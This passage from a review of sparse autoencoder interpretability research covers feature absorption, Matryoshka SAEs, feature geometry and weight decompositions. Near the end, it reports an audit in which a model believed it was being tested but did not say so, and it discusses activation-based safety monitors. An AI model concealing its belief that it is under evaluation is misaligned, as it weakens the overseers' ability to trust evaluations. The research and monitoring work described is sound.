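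Other latents often fired where the showcased ones did not. One of them fired near the word "brain" in contexts that the brain science latent missed. The team suggested that several latents may represent a broad topic together, so one latent's sensitivity would be a poor measure of how well the whole SAE captures the topic. But they could not explain every clear instance this way.

These gaps may not be caused by absorption. A latent labeled "brain science" may represent something narrower, in which case the label is wrong and the latent is working properly. To show absorption, the team would have needed to find the missing direction inside another latent, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". Either way, the texts on which a latent fires most strongly are a poor guide to what it misses.

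### Attempts at repair

Chanin and colleagues hoped that meta-SAEs, which Bussmann and others introduced in 2024, could help with absorption. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, and it can break a latent into parts. For example, one "Einstein" latent split into components including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A meta-SAE might likewise separate "starts with S" from the rest of the "short" latent. But this would only locate the absorbed direction, and the original "starts with S" latent would still not fire on "short".

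Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training instead. Bussmann and colleagues ordered the 65,536 latents in their main SAE and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. They required the same of the first 6,144, the first 14,336, and the first 30,720, and also trained the full set to reconstruct the vector. The loss adds up all five reconstruction errors.

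The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group includes the parent latent but not the child latent. When the input is f₁ + f₂, this group can reconstruct f₁ but misses f₂, for a squared error of 1. If full absorption keeps the parent latent from firing, the group reconstructs nothing and its squared error rises to 2. The protection depends on the parent being in an earlier group than the child, because absorption can still occur between two latents in the same group without raising any of the errors.

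Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, an otherwise similar SAE without the nesting, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, they found:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 percent longer. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and a female-names latent that fired on both.

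These scores use a looser measure of absorption from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb a feature. *SAEBench* compares over 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their reconstructions and the interpretability scores of their latents generally improved, but absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, but this advantage often disappeared at higher L0. They also ranked below several other types on reconstruction, so researchers who judged SAEs only by reconstruction and sparsity would have passed over the type that best avoids absorption.

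Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers, so later tests by other groups are useful. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues confirmed on GPT-2 small that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption than ordinary ones. Their own design allows a child latent to fire only when its assigned parent does. It performed about as well as the Matryoshka SAEs, but many of its latents never fired. They also tested the design proposed in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which chooses latents one after another to explain what the earlier ones left over. It reconstructed best but had more absorption than an ordinary SAE.

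Matryoshka training doesn't remove the problem completely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of SAE on image data. Matryoshka SAEs had less "hard" absorption, in which the parent latent doesn't fire. But they still had a "soft" form, in which the parent latent fires more weakly as its child fires more strongly. This resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues had seen in their toy runs, and a monitor that ignores weak activity could still miss it. The Matryoshka version with nested groups of latents also learned mostly abstract features. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE whose parents and children fire consistently might be more useful than a sparser one. Nobody has yet shown how much soft absorption matters in language models.

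Bussmann and colleagues concluded that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective, not from a fundamental limit of SAEs. The evidence supports their conclusion for hard absorption.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with probes

Even an SAE without absorption would have to compete with simpler tools. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had produced Gemma Scope, reported a similar result on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task with a direct use in safety. The tests included kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

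Linear probes on the model's activations were almost perfect, while single latents did much worse. Classifiers that combined around twenty latents worked well on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse than the probes on new kinds. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A probe needs labelled examples of the thing it should detect, so this result is weak evidence on whether SAEs can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But much of the hope for SAEs was that their latents would make good detectors, and here an older method that needs less compute did better. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and moved towards other approaches, but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

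## Jake Mendel on the arrangement of feature directions

Better SAEs could in principle fix the faults that Gurnee and Chanin found. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argues that even then, a list of the features would leave out how their directions are arranged. He assumes perfect reconstruction, latents that each match one clear feature, and descriptions that predict when each latent fires.

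### Rebuilding an activation space from a list

Mendel, who wrote the post at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks a complete explanation of a model's activation space should let another person build a working copy of it. The copy need not be identical, but the rest of the model should work just as well with it.

For an SAE, the description might list 100 million features, each with a short label, and give each activation vector as a sum of the directions of the features present. The directions could have any almost perpendicular arrangement. This last part comes from the superposition hypothesis, which treats overlaps between directions as undesirable side effects to be kept small, with no meaning of their own.

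Someone who followed these instructions would get a space in which the right features fire on the right text, but Mendel claims that a model could do much less with it. He considers it cheating to fix this by also sending the SAE's decoder matrix, which contains every direction, because nobody understands what the matrix contains. By that standard, the model's own weights would also count as an explanation.

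### A week on a circle

Mendel's main evidence comes from an early version of a paper by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The team grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, then rebuilt activation vectors using one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, one group placed the days of the week on a circle, and others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model. Although it is unsurprising that the weekdays have similar directions, Mendel finds it important that they are in calendar order.

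A small example shows why the order matters. Place seven arrows of unit length evenly around a circle, one for each weekday, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. Each day has a cosine similarity of 0.623 with its two neighbours, −0.223 with the next two and −0.901 with the two furthest away. Its total squared overlap with the other days is

2 × (0.623² + 0.223² + 0.901²) ≈ 2.5

Now shuffle the days, so that the order around the circle is Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Friday. The seven positions are the same as before, so every day still has a total of 2.5. If only the amount of interference mattered, the two arrangements would be equally good. But they differ in the rotation that leads from each day to the next:

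| Step | Calendar order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | 51° | 103° |
| Tuesday to Wednesday | 51° | 103° |
| Wednesday to Thursday | 51° | 206° |
| Thursday to Friday | 51° | 257° |
| Friday to Saturday | 51° | 206° |
| Saturday to Sunday | 51° | 103° |
| Sunday to Monday | 51° | 103° |

When the days are arranged in calendar order, one matrix maps each day to the next, and applying it three times adds three days. No single matrix does this when the order is shuffled, so the model would need something more like a lookup table.

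Language models seem to use the order. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that both models use them for arithmetic with days and months. This is the strongest part of Mendel's case because it connects the arrangement to what the model does.

Mendel also points to maps made with UMAP, an algorithm that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Maps of the decoder directions are full of structure, but they should look like random scatter if the labels contained everything important. Feature splitting also suggests that a latent's position is related to its meaning. This evidence is weaker than the circles, since an arrangement can reflect meaning without the model using that arrangement in its computation.

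### Three possible theories

Mendel sees three ways this could turn out. The arrangement may be a hodgepodge, with one explanation for a circle and a different one for a tetrahedron. Or a general theory of arrangement may supplement superposition, so that researchers would first list the features and then use the theory to describe where they lie. Or a new theory may replace superposition and also explain why SAEs work as well as they do. He gives the third possibility substantial probability.

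Mendel uses a thought experiment to explain how SAEs could work well even if their latents are not the model's units. He imagines a "semantic space" in which every sentence on the internet is a point, and the distance between two points is the difference in meaning between the sentences. The points would form clusters. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. These clusters would appear in any space arranged by meaning, because people write many similar sentences, even though the space was not built out of clusters. If training an SAE is like clustering, it could find clean, interpretable latents in such a space without finding the principle that organises it.

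The thought experiment shows only that this is possible. Mendel acknowledges that activation spaces are not really semantic spaces. He also says that as SAEs improve, rival theories have to explain more of the SAEs' success, which makes it more likely that the latents are the right units.

Engels and colleagues propose a revised hypothesis that is a candidate for the second kind of theory. In it, activation vectors are sums of features that may have several dimensions, and different features occupy almost perpendicular subspaces. A feature counts as truly two-dimensional only if it can't be split into two independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into alternatives that never occur together, as dog breeds might be. The hypothesis allows for the circle of weekdays, but it doesn't explain why the days are in order or how the subspaces are positioned relative to one another.

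### How common is such structure?

Eric Michaud, who was on the team that found the circles, replied to Mendel's post. He agreed that independent, almost perpendicular directions are the wrong basic picture, but he doubted that interesting arrangements are everywhere. Among about 2,000 groups of latents in Mistral 7B, only the groups for days and months had seemed clearly interesting.

Mendel had anticipated something like this. A circle fits in a plane, where it is easy to see, and researchers already knew to look for circles because they had found them in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Michaud's team judged the groups by eye from two-dimensional plots and, as he said, could have missed structure that such plots don't show. His count is good evidence that obvious shapes are rare among groups found by this method, but weak evidence about less obvious structure.

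Adam Scherlis strongly agreed with the post overall but questioned one part of this. He argued that the circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent modular addition, so it would turn up often whether or not people were looking for it.

Scherlis also pointed out a loophole. Mendel had allowed that a more sophisticated description might include the correlations between features. But the overlaps between every pair of directions determine the whole arrangement except for its overall rotation, so a defender of superposition could say that the circle is "just" correlations. A later reviewer of the post thought that Mendel's allowance was "giving the entire game away".

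"Correlation" here can mean either the overlap between two directions or how often two features occur together in text. Sending all the overlaps, about five quadrillion for 100 million features, amounts to sending the decoder matrix in another form. Co-occurrence is much less informative. If exactly one weekday feature is active on each weekday token, no two are ever active together, so the ordered and shuffled weeks look identical. The loophole therefore works only with the first meaning, which brings back the inscrutable matrix that Mendel had ruled out. Scherlis took the superposition hypothesis to mean that the total interference on a feature matters but not which features cause it, and he considered that version "pretty well falsified".

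Mendel couldn't see how arranging features in a tree, with general features as parents and specific ones as children, would explain a circle. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the absorption paper, answered that a tree could describe the large-scale structure even if small regions have shapes of their own. He also checked the weekday latents in GPT-2 small. Their decoder directions alone gave the right order, but the circle was much clearer in the reconstructed activation vectors, and the latents tended to fire on several days with different strengths. So some of the structure lies in how strongly the latents fire together, as well as in their directions.

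### Features or a curve

Anthropic's researchers accepted early that overlaps between feature directions can reflect meaning. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described clusters of similar features and speculated about feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces along which a feature's meaning varies continuously. But the researchers had no evidence that models compute with the arrangement of these directions.

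The circles paper prompted Olah to go further in Anthropic's July 2024 update. He stopped requiring linear features to be one-dimensional and asked only that they add and scale. A curve can do both if each point on it marks a direction with a fixed meaning, so that meaning changes with the angle and strength with distance from the origin. The weekday circles fit this quite well because their main axis of variation is strength, which makes the whole shape resemble a cone.

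Olah asked when it makes sense to call such a structure one feature instead of several that occur together. One sign would be continuity, such as the model placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues later reported that the circle of days of the week in Mistral 7B reflects a continuous notion of time.

Olah's redefinition concedes that features can form curves, but it doesn't predict which features will, and it doesn't answer Mendel's question about how everything else is arranged.

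A more substantial concession came from a study that Gurnee co-led at Anthropic. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model sees tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how much room is left:

1. **Counting.** The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Ten latents each cover a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and two or three are active at a time. Equivalently, the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation between them.
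2. **Comparing.** The line width lies on a similar curve. An attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and therefore responds when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.
3. **Deciding.** The remaining space and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

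When the team replaced the count in the six-dimensional subspace with a different one, the model broke lines in different places. The rotation in the second step works like the one that moves forward a day in the ordered week. That rotation would be impossible if the model stored the count along a single dimension, where a matrix can only stretch or shrink it.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They say the latents may describe the model truly but break it into many pieces and make it needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". The curve reduces this tax. They also defend the latents as a starting point. When they began with probes and interventions alone, they made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities the model was tracking. Dictionaries of different sizes also divided the curve in much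 the same way, so the latents were not arbitrary slices.

This amounts to accepting most of Mendel's argument about arrangement, because the two descriptions are equivalent only if the first includes the latents' directions and the weights that connect them. A reader couldn't tell from a list of labels such as "35 to 55 characters" that a rotation compares two counts. However, the study doesn't show that such geometry is everywhere. Character counts are easy to vary and measure, and the team relied on the latents alone for the more semantic parts of the task.

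### What SAEs do with curves

Mendel had suggested testing how SAEs represent structures that researchers already understand. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They first varied concepts such as age, temperature, colour and day in otherwise fixed sentences, and found that the activation vectors formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation vector between two points, say from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. This suggests that Michaud's two clear cases are an undercount, though the team deliberately chose concepts that vary continuously.

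They then asked how an SAE might represent such a curve. In the ideal case, a small, fixed group of latents spans the curve's subspace and is active at every point on it. At the other extreme, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. In the intermediate case, which the team calls dilution, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

All five types of SAE they trained, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed dilution on average. The SAEs used many more latents to reconstruct a curve than its dimensions required. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, each of which fired on one year in every ten, and others for the decade. Someone reading these latents one at a time could easily miss that they belong to a single timeline.

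The best way to find latents that belong together is unclear. Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures on latents for colours, days and temperature. Measures of whether latents fire together, or avoid firing together, separated the three concepts well, while similarity of decoder directions failed. Michaud, by contrast, had reported that his team found the circles using decoder similarity, and that a measure of joint firing produced nothing interesting. The two teams used different models and SAEs, and the 2026 comparison by Bhalla and colleagues used only three latents per concept, so it doesn't settle the question. With their preferred measure, Bhalla and colleagues also found a surface that nobody had labelled in advance, which represents measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text, but they describe this kind of search as an unreliable workaround.

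If decoder similarity is a poor guide, Mendel was right that lists of features leave out structure but partly wrong about where to look for it. Researchers would need to explain the model's curves, and the arrangement of an SAE's decoder directions would be a distorted by-product. That fits his third kind of theory better than his second.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves explain some earlier disappointing results with SAEs. Two SAEs may divide the same curve differently, which would make their latents look unstable. Pushing along one latent's direction may also move an activation vector off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them against the alternatives.

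### From activations to weights

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research took the worry behind the semantic space further in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguished features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of an activation space, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Studying a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations. For example, if some data lie on a complicated curve and a layer only rotates the whole space, an SAE may divide the curve into many latents even though the layer applies the same rotation to every part of it.

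In the discussion of the post, some readers replied that researchers can check a feature by changing it and watching the output. The team answered that a direction close to the right one would often pass the same test. Another reader thought that knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a great success, even without knowing how it divides them up. The team objected that a similar defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly. They agreed that their argument was not conclusive. Their main conclusion was that finding the model's features very likely requires information about how the model computes.

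One place to look for that information is the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v_c is in its input and writes the direction u_c in proportion. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary for any one input. Removing the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then not change the output much. The method searches for the combinations that change the output most.

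This test discourages feature splitting. Suppose a model handles all seven days of the week with one operation, and a decomposition splits that operation into one part per day. When the input is Monday, the other six parts are supposed to be unnecessary. But all the parts read the same direction, so removing those six changes the output and the decomposition fails the test.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as the latents of activation-based methods and showed less splitting. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The reduced splitting is encouraging, since Mendel had doubted that SAEs would overcome feature splitting on their current path. But his problem remains, because rotating a plane takes at least two such pieces, and someone would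 still have to notice that they work together.

The model was also tiny. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed the weights of Qwen-3-8B, which is more than a hundred times as large. A set of weights can be divided in many ways, so they tied each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. This makes the problem more manageable, but errors in the activation features can carry over to the weight decomposition.

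In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues more radically that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without any decomposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of the neuron "poles" his team examined have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. He agrees with Mendel that networks don't pack concepts together arbitrarily, but he would replace superposition with ordinary generalisation, in which a neuron's job extends to neighbouring cases. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

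### Anthropic's change of priorities

These are all attempts to find better units for a full explanation. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's team was putting less emphasis on its long-standing goal of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

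Lindsey's main reasons are practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output catches less, and investigators need to know why models have misbehaved. He also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. This fits Mendel's argument but doesn't confirm it, since the difficulty could have many causes. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

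One newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use a list of features. Instead, one copy of a model is trained to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Like an SAE, the method optimises reconstruction, so a description can score well without being faithful to what the model computes. The team therefore checked its findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

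SAEs are still used for narrower purposes. In June 2026, Anthropic called them valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviours, such as a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Its complaints were practical ones, that even a short transcript can activate thousands of latents and that many of them track syntax or particular words.
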